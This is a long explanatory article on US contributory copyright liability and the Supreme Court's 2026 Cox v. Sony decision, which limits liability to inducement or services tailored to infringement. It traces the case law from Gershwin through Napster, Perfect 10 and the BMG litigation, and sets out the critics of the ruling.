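# The test for contributory copyright infringement in Cox v. Sony

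## Liability for other people's copyright infringement before 2026

On March 25, 2026, the United States Supreme Court ruled for Cox in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Record labels had sued Cox, an internet provider, over music that its subscribers shared online. The Court held that a company that provides a service is liable for contributing to a user's copyright infringement only if it intended people to use the service to infringe. Under the ruling, a copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or sold a service tailored to infringement. For more than fifty years before the decision, federal appeals courts had used a looser test that depended mostly on what the provider knew.

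### Direct, contributory and vicarious liability

The owner of a US copyright has the exclusive right to copy the work, adapt it, distribute it, and perform or display it in public. Anyone who does one of these things without permission, and without a defense such as fair use, is a direct infringer. Direct infringers are liable even if they didn't know or intend that they were infringing, as when someone copies a photograph they honestly believe is free to use.

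Secondary liability is liability for someone else's infringement, and it is either contributory or vicarious. Suppose a department store rents floor space to a seller of pirated records. The seller is the direct infringer. The store has the right to supervise the seller's business and takes a percentage of the sales as rent, so it is vicariously liable, even if its managers did not know the records were pirated. Suppose another firm packs and ships the records for a flat fee. It has no control over the seller and no share of the sales, so it is not vicariously liable. But if it knows the records are pirated and ships them anyway, it is contributorily liable because it has knowingly helped the seller infringe.

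Both halves of the example come from real cases, which Judge Anderson discussed together in *Gershwin Publishing Corporation v. Columbia Artists Management, Inc.* (1971). CALI's casebook chapter, *Chapter 10*, lists two elements for each kind of liability. A company is vicariously liable if it has both the right and the ability to stop the infringement and profits directly from it. Contributory liability requires knowledge of the infringing activity and conduct that induces, causes or materially contributes to it. Both require a direct infringer, so if the customers did nothing unlawful, the claim against the company that served them fails.

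### A rule that judges made

Nothing in the Copyright Act expressly makes one person liable for another's infringement. The Patent Act does have such provisions. A casebook from Duke Law (2014) contrasts this with copyright, where judges developed all of secondary liability without even an open-ended clause to build on. The Supreme Court first found contributory infringement in 1911, in *Kalem Co. v. Harper Brothers*. Kalem had filmed scenes from the novel *Ben-Hur* without a license and sold the film for public showing. The Court held Kalem liable even though it did not exhibit the film itself.

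Congress came closest to addressing liability for other people's infringement when it rewrote the statute in 1976. Section 106 of the new Act gave the copyright owner the exclusive rights "to do and to authorize" the listed activities. The law professor Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, quotes the House committee's explanation that the words "to authorize" were "intended to avoid any question as to the liability of contributory infringers." The committee's example was a person who lawfully obtains a copy of a film and makes a business of renting it to others for unauthorized public showings. The committee also explained that it had rejected an amendment to protect the owners of establishments such as nightclubs from liability when an independent contractor infringes copyright on the premises. It saw no reason to change the existing law, under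 which an owner who supervised the place or controlled the program, and expected to gain from it, was liable.

Ochoa takes the committee reports as evidence that Congress expected courts to carry on the common-law tradition, and adds that Congress apparently did not foresee judges who would be reluctant to read such reports. The reports make it hard to argue that Congress in 1976 wanted secondary liability to disappear, but they are much less help in determining its scope. To authorize something usually means to give permission for it, and a company that merely keeps serving a customer has not obviously given permission for anything. The film-rental example involves someone whose whole business is supplying the infringing shows. Neither the statute nor the reports define how much help is too much, or what the helper must know.

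### Gershwin and the material contribution test

Most later courts followed a case about the performance of one song. Columbia Artists Management, or CAMI, managed concert artists. In towns too small for a commercial promoter, it built audiences through nonprofit concert associations. A field representative got local citizens to form an association, helped them choose artists and draw up a budget, and then ran a one-week drive to sell memberships. CAMI booked about 3,000 of these community concerts a year. On January 9, 1965, at a concert of the Port Washington association in New York, two singers performed "Bess, You Is My Woman Now" without a license. ASCAP, which licenses music for composers and publishers, brought a test case.

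CAMI admitted that the singers and the association had infringed, and conceded that it had deliberately made no effort to clear the rights. Its only defense was that it was not responsible for the infringement. The trial judge, Solomon (1970), rejected this defense in *Gershwin Pub. Corp. v. Columbia Artists Management, Inc.* CAMI helped plan and print the programs, so it knew that artists were performing copyrighted music, and it helped prepare the budgets, so it knew that the associations paid no license fees. Solomon awarded $250, the statutory minimum at the time.

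The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighboring states, affirmed. It said that a person who knows of the infringing activity and "induces, causes or materially contributes to the infringing conduct of another" may be liable as a contributory infringer. According to Ochoa, every appeals court that considered the issue adopted this test, called the material contribution test.

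CAMI had created the association, recruited the audience and taken a commission on the artists' fees, and Anderson found it liable for both vicarious and contributory infringement. A much narrower rule would have been enough to hold it liable. The court's wording also covers a business that only supplies an ordinary service, if the service helps the infringement enough and the business knows enough about it. Later courts had to decide how much help and knowledge were enough, often in cases about the internet.

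### Napster and specific knowledge

Napster's software let people copy music files from each other's computers. The company's servers held an index of file names but none of the music. When a user searched the index for a song, the server supplied the internet address of someone who had it, and the user's computer copied the file directly from that person's computer. Users copied a great deal of music this way without Napster itself making any copies. The trial court found that as much as 87 percent of the files available may have been copyrighted.

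Napster's best argument rested on the 1984 *Betamax* decision, in which the Supreme Court had refused to hold the maker of a video recorder liable just because it knew that some buyers might infringe with it. In *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, accepted part of this argument. The court would not infer that Napster knew of infringement merely because people could use its system to infringe. An operator with no specific information about infringing activity could not be liable for the structure of its network alone.

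Napster, though, had been notified by the recording industry's trade association of more than 12,000 specific infringing files, and the songs were still available. In an internal document, co-founder Sean Parker also mentioned the need to stay ignorant of users' real names and addresses "since they are exchanging pirated music." The court held that an operator who learns of specific infringing material on its system and fails to remove it both knows of the infringement and contributes to it. It also held that Napster's supplying "the site and facilities" for the copying was enough to count as material contribution.

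The court was stricter still on vicarious liability. Free music drew the users on whom Napster's future revenue depended, and Napster had reserved the right to close any account for any reason. The judges wrote that a company with such a right must exercise it "to its fullest extent" to escape vicarious liability. The court was ruling at a preliminary stage, on whether the labels were likely to win, but Napster shut down because it could not comply with the modified injunction.

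The requirement of specific knowledge protects an operator who knows only that some of its users infringe. But copyright owners can create specific knowledge by sending the operator notices of infringement. After *Napster*, a company that received enough notices could be liable for contributory infringement if it was able to act on them and didn't.

### Perfect 10 and "simple measures"

Six years later, the issue was exactly what the company had to do. Perfect 10 sold photographs of nude models to subscribers. Other websites republished them without permission, and Google's image search showed thumbnails of them and linked to the full-size pictures. Perfect 10 sent Google notices from May 2001 through 2005. In *Perfect 10, Inc. v. Amazon.com, Inc.*, Judge Ikuta (2007) concluded for the Ninth Circuit that Google did not itself display the full-size images, because they were stored on other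 people's computers and Google sent only directions for finding them. The remaining issue for those images was whether Google was secondarily liable.

The trial judge had thought Google's help immaterial because Google neither promoted the infringing sites nor provided them with much revenue. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, reasoning that Google helped those sites reach a worldwide audience, even though it gave every other site the same help. The court held that a computer system operator can be contributorily liable if it actually knows that specific infringing material is available through its system, and continues to provide access when it could have taken "simple measures to prevent further damage." It sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether Google met this test, because the parties disputed whether the notices were adequate and whether Google had any feasible way to block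 the images.

Google fared better on vicarious liability. It had no contract that let it stop other people's websites from copying pictures, and although it could expel a site from its advertising program, the site could keep infringing afterwards. Ikuta explained that contributory liability concerns a defendant's failure to stop its own actions that facilitate infringement, while vicarious liability concerns its failure to make someone else stop infringing.

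Between *Napster* and *Perfect 10* the Supreme Court had decided *Grokster* (2005), which held distributors of file-sharing software liable for inducing infringement and described contributory liability in terms of intent. The Ninth Circuit had to reconcile its knowledge test with this doctrine, and did so using the general tort principle that a person who goes ahead knowing that a result is substantially certain to follow counts as having intended it. On this reasoning a provider that knowingly failed to prevent infringement could be treated as if it had meant to encourage it. In *Cox v. Sony*, the copyright lawyer Band (2026) argues that *Grokster* had already replaced the *Gershwin* standard with one of culpable intent, and that the lower courts were wrong to keep applying their old precedents. The Ninth Circuit had rejected that reading in a footnote, saying that nothing in *Grokster*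 suggested that inducement was the only route to contributory liability. Much of the disagreement about *Cox* stems from this dispute over how to read *Grokster*.

### The safe harbor

Online companies were worried about liability for their users' infringement well before *Napster*, and in 1998 they persuaded Congress to limit it. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act created a safe harbor in section 512 of the Copyright Act. A provider that qualifies owes no money for its users' infringements, whether the claim is direct, contributory or vicarious, and courts can issue only narrow injunctions against it.

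Congress sorted providers by what they do. Section 512(a), in the U.S. Code's *Limitations On Liability Relating to Material Online* (2023), covers "transmitting, routing, or providing connections for" material, which is the business of access providers, the companies that connect people to the internet. Subsection (b) covers caching, the temporary storage of material to speed up access to it. Subsection (c) covers hosting providers, which store what their users post, and subsection (d) covers search engines, directories and others that point users to material elsewhere.

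Hosts, caches and search engines must follow a notice-and-takedown procedure. When a copyright owner sends a host a notice that identifies infringing material, the host must promptly remove the material or block access to it. The host then tells the user, who can object with a counter-notice. If the user objects, the host must put the material back within 10 to 14 business days unless the person who complained files a lawsuit, according to the summary of the statute in *Title 17 Copyrights* on the website PolicyRisk.

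A host must also act without any notice if it actually knows of infringing material or is aware of facts that make the infringement apparent ("red flag" knowledge). It loses protection if it profits directly from infringing activity that it has the right and ability to control. Ochoa explains that courts have read these conditions narrowly. Either kind of knowledge must concern specific infringing activity, because section 512 imposes no duty to monitor users or look for infringement. Control must mean more than the power to delete a file, since otherwise a host that removed material as the statute requires would prove that it had the control that forfeits protection. The case law on contributory liability gradually moved toward the same pattern, and the *Perfect 10* test, with its specific knowledge and simple measures, is much like the conditions for hosts.

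Notice and takedown works poorly for access providers. When a subscriber shares a song over a home connection, the file is stored on the subscriber's own computer and passes through the provider's network in moments. By the time a notice arrives, the transfer is over and the provider has no copy to delete. Congress therefore left access providers out of the notice-and-takedown system.

To qualify for protection, all four kinds of provider must adopt and reasonably implement a policy of terminating the accounts of repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances." The statute defines neither "repeat infringer" nor "appropriate circumstances," so the courts have had to interpret them. In a case against MP3tunes, an online music company, the Second Circuit held that the trial judge had defined "repeat infringer" too narrowly. A host can remove individual files and keep termination as a backstop,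 but an access provider does not have that option. Although it can send warnings or suspend service, its only lasting remedy is to cut off the connection, which ends lawful as well as infringing use for everyone in the household.

The safe harbor is optional, and a provider does not infringe merely by failing to qualify for it. Under section 512(l), that failure must not count against a defense that the provider's conduct was lawful. The copyright owner still has to prove liability under the ordinary rules, but if the owner succeeds, the safe harbor does not protect the provider.

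### What infringement costs

That protection is valuable because of how US law calculates damages. A copyright owner can seek either its actual losses plus the infringer's profits, or statutory damages, which require no proof of loss. Section 504(c) of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* (2024) sets statutory damages at $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, "as the court considers just." If the owner proves that the infringement was willful, the maximum rises to $150,000. Sprigman (2022) notes that an award can drop to $200 per work when the infringement was innocent.

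Statutory damages are counted per work, however many times people copied it. In the explanation reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Historical and Revision Notes*, the drafters wrote that one infringer of one work owes a single award "no matter how many acts of infringement are involved in the action." That rule limits damages when one popular song is copied a million times, but it does little for a company whose many customers will copy thousands of different songs. For 1,000 works, the ordinary range is $750,000 to $30 million, and the maximum rises to $150 million if the infringement was willful. Two or more infringers responsible for the same infringement are also jointly and severally liable, so the owner can collect the full amount from whichever of them has the money, which is seldom the subscriber.

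Legal scholars Samuelson and Wheatland call the United States an outlier among copyright systems for letting plaintiffs choose statutory damages, and they criticize the law for giving little guidance on where in the range an award should fall. They also cite a 2005 Second Circuit decision for the rule that constructive knowledge, meaning good reason to know, is enough to make infringement willful. On that view, the same notices that made a provider liable under the material contribution test could also raise the maximum award for each work from $30,000 to $150,000.

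## The case against Cox Communications, from the notices to the Supreme Court

Cox Communications sold internet, telephone and cable television service to about 6 million American homes and businesses. In July 2018, according to IP Update's *Yo-Ho-No Vicarious Liability for Online Piracy Without Financial Benefit* (2024), Sony Music and 52 other music companies sued Cox, but not its subscribers, over songs the subscribers had shared online. The companies complained that they had repeatedly warned Cox about these subscribers in 2013 and 2014, and that Cox had kept most of them as customers.

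### The notices

Many of the subscribers shared music through BitTorrent, a set of rules that lets computers send files directly to one another. A BitTorrent user downloads pieces of a file from several people at once and can pass on those pieces while waiting for the rest. To trade pieces, the computers need each other's internet protocol (IP) addresses, the numbers that networks use to deliver data to the right connection. Anyone who joins can therefore see the others' addresses.

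The Recording Industry Association of America, the labels' trade group, hired the anti-piracy company MarkMonitor to look for its members' songs on these networks. When MarkMonitor found someone downloading or distributing one of these songs, it notified that person's internet provider. It sent Cox 163,148 notices during the 22 months covered by the lawsuit, according to the Fourth Circuit's *Sony Music Entertainment v. Cox Communications* (2024), the appeals court ruling that the Supreme Court later reversed. That averages roughly 240 notices a day.

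Only the provider can match an IP address to a customer's account. Members of a household usually share one address, along with any guest or neighbor who has the Wi-Fi password. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioners* (2025) points out that the accounts with the most notices generally belonged to hotels, hospitals, apartment buildings, universities and regional internet providers, some of which served tens of thousands of people. From a notice, Cox could learn that someone had used a particular connection to share a particular song, but not who had done it.

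### Thirteen strikes

Cox counted the notices against each subscriber. Judge Motz described Cox's responses in the Fourth Circuit's *BMG Rights Management v. Cox Communications* (2018), an earlier case about the same policy. Cox did nothing about the first notice. For each of the next six, it emailed the subscriber a warning. After the eighth and ninth, it restricted the subscriber to a single web page containing a warning, but the subscriber could restore full service with one click on an acknowledgment. After the tenth and eleventh, it suspended the connection until the subscriber called a technician, who explained the reason, advised removing the infringing files and turned the service back on. After the twelfth, it followed the same procedure with a more specialized technician. Cox considered terminating the account only after the thirteenth notice, and it never terminated an account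 automatically.

Even a persistent infringer might not reach thirteen strikes, because Cox counted no more than one notice per subscriber per day and reset the count every six months. Cox also limited how many notices it would accept from each sender per day, eventually allowing 600 from the Recording Industry Association of America, and did not count any notices above the limit as strikes.

During the period covered by the labels' lawsuit, Cox terminated 32 subscribers for violating its acceptable use policy and more than 600,000 for not paying their bills. The policy also prohibited other misconduct, so fewer than 32 may have been terminated for infringement. The comparison with unpaid bills is a little unfair, since a company can check a missed payment in its own records, whereas a notice is an outsider's accusation against an unnamed person. But it shows that Cox could disconnect people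 when it wanted to. Cox argued in its defense that its warnings worked, and it produced data meant to show how much each step reduced further infringement.

### How Cox lost the safe harbor

The music publisher BMG had sued Cox in November 2014. BMG's agent, Rightscorp, sent notices that offered to release subscribers from liability in exchange for twenty or thirty dollars, and Cox refused to forward notices with such offers. In the fall of 2011, Cox began deleting everything Rightscorp sent without looking at it, including millions of notices sent on BMG's behalf.

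Cox claimed the protection of section 512, arguing that the termination requirement for "repeat infringers" covered only people whom a court had held liable more than once. Under that interpretation, a provider would almost never have to disconnect anyone. The Fourth Circuit rejected this reading because "infringer" ordinarily means someone who infringes, and Congress had referred to court findings elsewhere in the statute when it meant them.

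The court then considered how Cox had applied its own policy, which the company's emails showed clearly. Employees used "DMCA," short for the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, to mean copyright complaints. In 2009 Jason Zabek, who ran the team that handled these complaints, told his staff that they could reactivate customers terminated for "DMCA" and restart their count. He called this "an unwritten semi-policy," and someone else summarized it as "DMCA = reactivate." Zabek told another employee that one termination satisfied the safe harbor, after which Cox could start over and "collect a few extra weeks of payments."

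In September 2012 Cox stopped the routine reactivations. An internal email to a new employee read, "We now terminate, for real." But terminations then fell from an average of 15.5 a month to less than one. Cox terminated 21 subscribers between September 2012 and the end of October 2014, and at least 17 of those had also paid late or used too much bandwidth. Over the same period it issued more than 500,000 warnings and temporary suspensions. In one case a manager told an employee to suspend a customer "one LAST time" instead of terminating the account, noting that the customer paid more than $400 a month.

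Cox argued that a few lapses were forgivable and that the statute let it decide when termination was appropriate. The court accepted that providers need some flexibility, but found no sign that Cox had applied any standard other than avoiding lost revenue. It held that Cox had failed to implement its policy in any consistent or meaningful way. The labels' claims covered the same period, so Cox could not use the safe harbor in their lawsuit either.

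BMG did not keep its $25 million verdict. The trial judge had told the jury that Cox was liable if it "knew or should have known" of the infringement. The Fourth Circuit held that negligence was not enough and ordered a new trial, where BMG would have to prove that Cox knew of specific instances of infringement or had deliberately avoided learning of them. Motz gave the example of a company that leases video recorders, learns that certain customers are infringing with them, and renews those customers' leases anyway. The company knows that more infringement is substantially certain to follow, so a court may presume that it intends the infringement. Cox and BMG settled before the new trial, but the labels based their own case against Cox on this reasoning.

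### The billion-dollar verdict

The labels' case went to a federal jury in Alexandria, Virginia, in 2019 (Stohr, 2026, *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits*). Judge O'Grady had already ruled that the notices proved Cox knew of the infringement, which left the jury to decide whether Cox had contributed to it. The labels limited their claims to subscribers with three or more notices.

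Over twelve days, the jurors saw internal messages much like those in the BMG case. In one, an employee predicted that a customer would "likely fail again" but suggested giving him another chance, and mentioned that the customer paid $317.63 a month. The message that the Department of Justice later called the central email referred to the DMCA in crude terms. The Department thought it expressed the frustration of an employee overwhelmed by automated notices. The Fourth Circuit thought that the jury could reasonably see contempt for the law in such messages. Even contempt for a copyright statute, however, would not by itself show that Cox wanted its customers to break it.

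The jury found Cox liable for contributory and vicarious infringement of 10,017 works and found the infringement willful. It awarded $99,830.29 per work, which is $1 billion divided by 10,017, so the jurors probably chose the total first.

The jury could not have awarded that total without finding willfulness. The ordinary maximum of $30,000 per work would have limited the award to about $300.5 million. The willful maximum of $150,000 per work raised the limit to just over $1.5 billion. The minimum in either case was $750 per work, or about $7.5 million. The court instructed the jury to choose a fair amount, considering factors such as Cox's profits from the infringement, the expenses it had saved and the need to punish it.

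Cox also disputed the number of works. It argued that 2,235 of the sound recordings were versions of compositions that were also on the labels' list, so the labels were collecting twice for the same song. At the jury's rate, those recordings accounted for about $223 million. O'Grady agreed that a composition and a recording of it should earn only one award. But Cox had not given the jury the evidence to match them up, and he refused to use lists that Cox drew up after the trial to reduce the verdict.

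### The Fourth Circuit's 2024 ruling

Cox won part of its appeal in February 2024. Judge Rushing, writing for the Fourth Circuit, reversed the finding of vicarious liability because Cox had not profited directly from the infringement. The court could not tell how much that finding had influenced the jury's award, so it threw out the whole $1 billion and ordered a new trial on damages. But the court upheld the finding of willful contributory infringement, so a new jury could have awarded damages in the same range, up to $1.5 billion.

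Contributory liability still required knowledge and a material contribution. Cox argued on appeal that a notice about last month's sharing does not prove that the same subscriber is substantially certain to infringe again, which looks like a good argument on knowledge. Rushing agreed that the issue required a prediction, and said that a jury could have weighed the notices against Cox's data on how well its warnings worked. But Cox had attacked only the quality of the notices in the trial court, so the Fourth Circuit held that it was too late to raise this argument. It therefore never decided whether three notices are enough to make future infringement substantially certain.

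On material contribution, Cox argued that an internet connection has many lawful uses and that merely failing to prevent infringement is not culpable. The court agreed that such a failure is not enough without other evidence of intent, but held that supplying a product to someone the supplier knows will use it to infringe is culpable in itself. Rushing compared this to lending a friend a hammer knowing he will use it to break into a cash machine.

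As evidence of intent, the court pointed out that Cox knew of specific repeat infringement, had traced it to particular accounts, and kept serving those accounts to protect its revenue even though it believed the infringement would continue. It also cited Cox's increasingly lenient procedures and the tone of its internal messages. Rushing acknowledged that the record also showed that Cox had made efforts against infringement. But an appeals court must view the evidence in the winner's favor and uphold the verdict if a reasonable jury could have reached it.

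Most of this evidence shows that Cox knew about the infringement and put its revenue first. None of it shows that Cox encouraged anyone to infringe, or that it would have minded if every subscriber had stopped infringing. The court had relied on a similar point when it rejected vicarious liability, noting that Cox would have collected the same monthly fees if all the infringement had ended. The contributory verdict therefore depended on the rule from the BMG case that a company can be treated as intending what it knows will follow from its service.

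### Two questions for the Supreme Court

In August 2024, both sides asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. The Court asked for the federal government's views that November. In May 2025, the government urged it to take up both questions Cox had raised (Bloomberg Government, *High Court Should Take Up $1 Billion Copyright Case, US Says*, 2025). On June 30, the Court agreed to hear Cox's appeal and turned down the labels' petition, which concerned vicarious liability.

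Cox's first question in the Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2025) was whether a provider can be liable for material contribution "merely because it knew" of infringement on certain accounts and left them connected. The second was whether knowing about someone else's direct infringement is enough to make a provider's own infringement willful. The wording of the first question favored Cox, because the Fourth Circuit had said the evidence showed more than a mere failure to act.

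The Department of Justice supported Cox on both questions. It argued that a contributory infringer must want the infringement to happen, and that Cox was at worst indifferent to it. Cox had offered everyone the same service on the same terms and had not encouraged anyone to infringe. The Department thought the hammer comparison was a poor one, because the defendant in the real case had joined a conspiracy and delivered the hammer to a restaurant parking lot at one in the morning, with the crime already under way. It likened Cox to a hardware store that sells hammers to anyone, including known thieves.

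The Department relied heavily on two Supreme Court decisions about aiding and abetting. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), victims of a terrorist attack had sued social media companies for letting the Islamic State use their platforms. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico had sued gun manufacturers over sales to dealers who supplied traffickers. The Court rejected both claims. The labels replied that *Taamneh* was not a copyright case and did not involve companies that knowingly kept serving specific wrongdoers. The Department answered that the *Taamneh* plaintiffs had alleged exactly that, and that it would be strange to hold an internet provider to a stricter standard for pirated songs than a platform for terrorism.

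It also warned that a provider that could face damages on this scale would have good reason to disconnect any account that drew complaints, and would be especially wary of serving a university or a hospital, where someone is almost bound to infringe. The labels said the safe harbor removed this risk. The Department considered the safe harbor's scope too unsettled, and the potential damages too large, for a provider to rely on it completely.

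The Department argued that the willfulness instruction was wrong because it allowed the jury to find Cox's infringement willful if Cox knew that its subscribers were breaking the law. In civil cases, willfulness usually means that defendants knew their own conduct was unlawful or recklessly disregarded the risk that it was. Cox could have known that a subscriber was infringing and still have believed, reasonably and in good faith, that it was allowed to keep providing the connection. The labels answered that materially contributing to conduct one knows to be illegal is reckless by definition. The Department objected that the instruction would make nearly every contributory infringer a willful one, although Congress had reserved the higher maximum for the worst cases.

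The government did not ask for a rule as narrow as the one the Court adopted. It wrote that inducement and selling a product with no significant lawful use were "not necessarily exclusive" ways of proving intent, so a plaintiff might be able to prove it another way.

### The argument and the judgment

The Court heard the case on December 1, 2025. Joshua Rosenkranz argued for Cox, Malcolm Stewart for the government and Paul Clement for the labels, according to the docket in SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Mann (2026) wrote that the justices had seemed deeply skeptical of the judgment against Cox during the argument, and that the result surprised no one who had watched it.

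On March 25, 2026, all nine justices voted to reverse, but they split 7–2 on the reasons. Justice Thomas wrote for the Court, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Alito, Kagan, Gorsuch, Kavanaugh and Barrett. The majority held that Cox was not liable because it had neither induced infringement nor provided a service tailored to it. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but would not have limited contributory liability to those two theories.

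Mitch Glazier, the head of the recording industry's association, responded that the jury had based its verdict on "overwhelming evidence that the company knowingly facilitated theft" (PBS, *Supreme Court sides with Cox in copyright battle with record labels*, 2026). Under the new rule, knowingly facilitating infringement isn't enough for contributory liability, so that evidence no longer mattered even if he was right about it.

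The Supreme Court sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit for further proceedings. Little seems to remain for that court to decide, since the labels had already lost on vicarious liability and the Supreme Court had declined to hear their appeal on that issue. The formal judgment, *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), also ordered the labels to pay Cox $11,599.75 in costs, nearly all of it for printing.

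The justices did not directly answer the second question. Ochoa notes that it received little attention at the argument, and infers from the rest of the decision that merely knowing of someone else's infringement will not make a contributory infringer willful. The issue now matters much less for contributory liability, because a provider is liable only if it intended the infringement. It could still matter a great deal in vicarious cases, because the instruction the Fourth Circuit approved in the BMG case applied to vicarious as well as contributory infringement. If other courts follow that approach, a notice about a customer's infringement could expose a vicariously liable company to the higher maximum.

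## Why the Court allowed only two routes to liability

Justice Thomas's majority opinion is ten pages long, and by Ochoa's count four of those pages cover the facts and the history of the case. The Supreme Court's argument for limiting contributory liability takes up about three. It has seven steps:

1. The Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement.
2. When Congress intends to impose secondary liability, it ordinarily does so expressly. Thomas cited *Central Bank of Denver v. First Interstate Bank of Denver* (1994), in which the Court refused to let private investors sue people who had only aided a securities fraud.
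3. The Court's precedents have nevertheless recognized "specific forms" of secondary copyright liability that are older than the Act.
4. The Court is "loath to expand" secondary liability beyond those precedents.
5. A provider is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use its service to infringe.
6. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or that the service is tailored to infringement.
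7. Merely knowing that people will infringe with a service does not prove intent. Thomas quoted *Kalem*, *Betamax* and *Grokster* for this.

Thomas applied the rule to Cox in only two paragraphs. In his view, the Fourth Circuit went wrong by relying on its own earlier decision, which had established "a new form of contributory liability."

All the justices agreed that contributory liability requires intent. Justice Sotomayor wrote that the majority stated this requirement correctly but erred "in the very next sentence," where it limited the ways of proving intent to two. Much of the scholarly argument about *Cox* concerns that sentence.

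### From two routes to the only two

Both routes were familiar before *Cox*. In *Kalem* and *Grokster*, the Court held that someone who promotes infringement can be liable for it. In *Betamax*, it held that selling a video recorder did not make Sony liable, because the machine was capable of substantial noninfringing uses. That holding implied that a seller could be liable for selling a product with no such uses.

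But before *Cox*, the Court had never held that these were the only two routes. Finding two kinds of conduct sufficient for liability does not decide whether a third would also be sufficient. Ochoa identifies the restriction to two routes as the new element in *Cox*, because earlier decisions had established liability if a plaintiff showed either one, and now a plaintiff apparently has no other way to win.

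Thomas cited one page of *Grokster* and two pages of *Betamax* to support the word "only," but none of those pages rules out other ways of proving intent. The *Grokster* page describes a contributory infringer as someone who intentionally induces or encourages infringement. The *Betamax* pages explain when patent law lets a company sell an ordinary product that some buyers will use to infringe.

Thomas took the two routes from Justice Ginsburg's separate opinion in *Grokster*, which he cited five times. Ginsburg wrote that liability "may be predicated on" actively encouraging infringement through specific acts, or on distributing a product that people use to infringe, if the product is not capable of "substantial" or "commercially significant" noninfringing uses. Ochoa points out that she did not suggest these were the only grounds for liability, and that she never used the word "tailored."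 Only two other justices, Chief Justice Rehnquist and Justice Kennedy, joined her opinion. A later majority may adopt a concurrence, as seven justices have now done with this one, but her opinion is weak evidence that liability was already limited to these two grounds.

### The patent statute

Ginsburg's two categories correspond to two subsections of the Patent Act that Congress enacted in 1952, and Thomas cited this match to support his rule. Section 271(b) reads, "Whoever actively induces infringement of a patent shall be liable as an infringer."

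Under Section 271(c), a company that sells a component of a patented invention, or a material for use in a patented process, is liable if the item is a material part of the invention and the company knows it is "especially made or especially adapted" for infringement. The company is not liable for selling a "staple article," meaning an ordinary product suitable for substantial noninfringing use. The Stanford law professor Goldstein, in *Prof. Goldstein on Cox v. Sony (Excerpt from His Treatise)*, gives the example of salt tablets that fit a patented salt dispenser. People can use the tablets in other ways, so the dispenser's patent owner cannot control who sells them.

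The Court took these rules from patent law one at a time, each to solve the problem in front of it. It adopted the staple article doctrine in *Betamax* and inducement in *Grokster*, where it called the inducement rule "a sensible one for copyright." In *Cox* it went further and treated the patent list as complete for copyright. The patent scholar Crouch (2026), in *Knowledge Isn’t Enough*, describes this as a continuation of the Court's long effort to treat the patent and copyright doctrines in parallel.

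Treating the list as complete needs more justification than the earlier borrowing did, because judges in patent cases are interpreting a list that Congress wrote for patent law. Ochoa objects that the majority took its boundaries for copyright from "a different statute." He attributes this to textualism, the view that judges should keep to the words Congress enacted. On his reading, the majority thought Congress had done its job properly in patent law and did not want to go beyond those limits in copyright.

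But Thomas took the sentence he quoted about the Copyright Act's silence from a passage in *Betamax* that reaches the opposite conclusion. Justice Stevens went on to write that the silence "does not preclude" secondary liability, because courts impose it "in virtually all areas of the law." He also acknowledged "substantial differences between the patent and copyright laws," even as he borrowed from patent law to decide a copyright case.

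The match between the two fields is also fairly loose. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Court held that inducing patent infringement requires knowledge that the induced acts infringe a patent. Someone who believes this is highly probable and deliberately avoids finding out counts as knowing it, but someone who is merely reckless does not. Section 271(c) also requires knowledge. Thomas, by contrast, defined a tailored service only by what people can do with it, although he presented the definition as a way to prove the provider's intent.

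Goldstein's main objection is to this combination. The *Betamax* test was objective, since courts looked at what people could do with a product and not at what the seller wanted. It was meant to stop copyright owners from controlling the market for ordinary equipment, much as the patent version protects people who sell salt tablets. Goldstein argues that turning it into a test of intent will make it harder for companies to plan new products and services, and that the phrase "tailored to infringement" has no source in the Copyright Act or earlier copyright cases. Part of this objection applies to *Grokster*, though, because the Court had already explained there that *Betamax* limited when judges could infer guilty intent from a product's design or uses.

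### What counted as an expansion

Thomas wrote that holding Cox liable would expand secondary liability. He was right as far as the Supreme Court's own copyright decisions go, because the Court had never held anyone liable for copyright infringement just for continuing to serve known infringers. But *Cox* greatly narrowed the law that federal appeals courts had been applying since 1971. Rub, in *The Cox Shock*, writes that Thomas "essentially dismantled" the framework of specific knowledge and material contribution. Ochoa complains that the majority discussed none of the lower-court decisions that had built it. According to Band, Shira Perlmutter, who heads the US Copyright Office as Register of Copyrights, made a similar criticism and said that Congress might have to correct the ruling.

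The majority's baseline is hard to defend by its own standard. Thomas gave weight to forms of liability that predated the Copyright Act, but the Second Circuit decided *Gershwin* five years before Congress passed the current Act in 1976, while *Betamax* and *Grokster* came afterwards. Thomas could answer that *Kalem*, decided in 1911, is older than all three. Both routes have some root in that case, because the Court stressed that Kalem had advertised its films for the infringing use and had made them especially for that use. Thomas could add that an appeals court's ruling does not bind the Supreme Court. Still, if Congress left the existing law of secondary liability alone in 1976, the law it left in place included *Gershwin*.

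*Grokster* itself creates another difficulty for the two-route limit. The Ninth Circuit had read *Betamax* as protecting the distributor of any product capable of substantial lawful use, even when other evidence showed that the distributor wanted people to infringe. The Supreme Court reversed, explaining that *Betamax* was not meant to "foreclose rules of fault-based liability derived from the common law." Inducement was one such rule, and nothing in the explanation suggests that it was the only one. Ochoa and Sotomayor both regard this passage as contradicting the two-route limit, and Thomas did not discuss it.

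One of Thomas's own examples fits poorly with the limit. To illustrate inducement, he cited *Henry v. A. B. Dick Co.* (1912), a patent case. The A. B. Dick Company sold a patented duplicating machine on the condition that buyers use only the company's ink in it. A dealer named Henry sold a can of ink to one of those buyers, knowing about the condition and expecting her to use the ink in the machine. The Court concluded that Henry had made the sale "with the purpose and intent" that she use it that way. It did not base that conclusion on advertising, and ink has many lawful uses. Henry was liable for supplying a particular customer whom he expected to infringe, which is close to what the record labels accused Cox of doing. The Court overruled the decision five years later, but on a different point.

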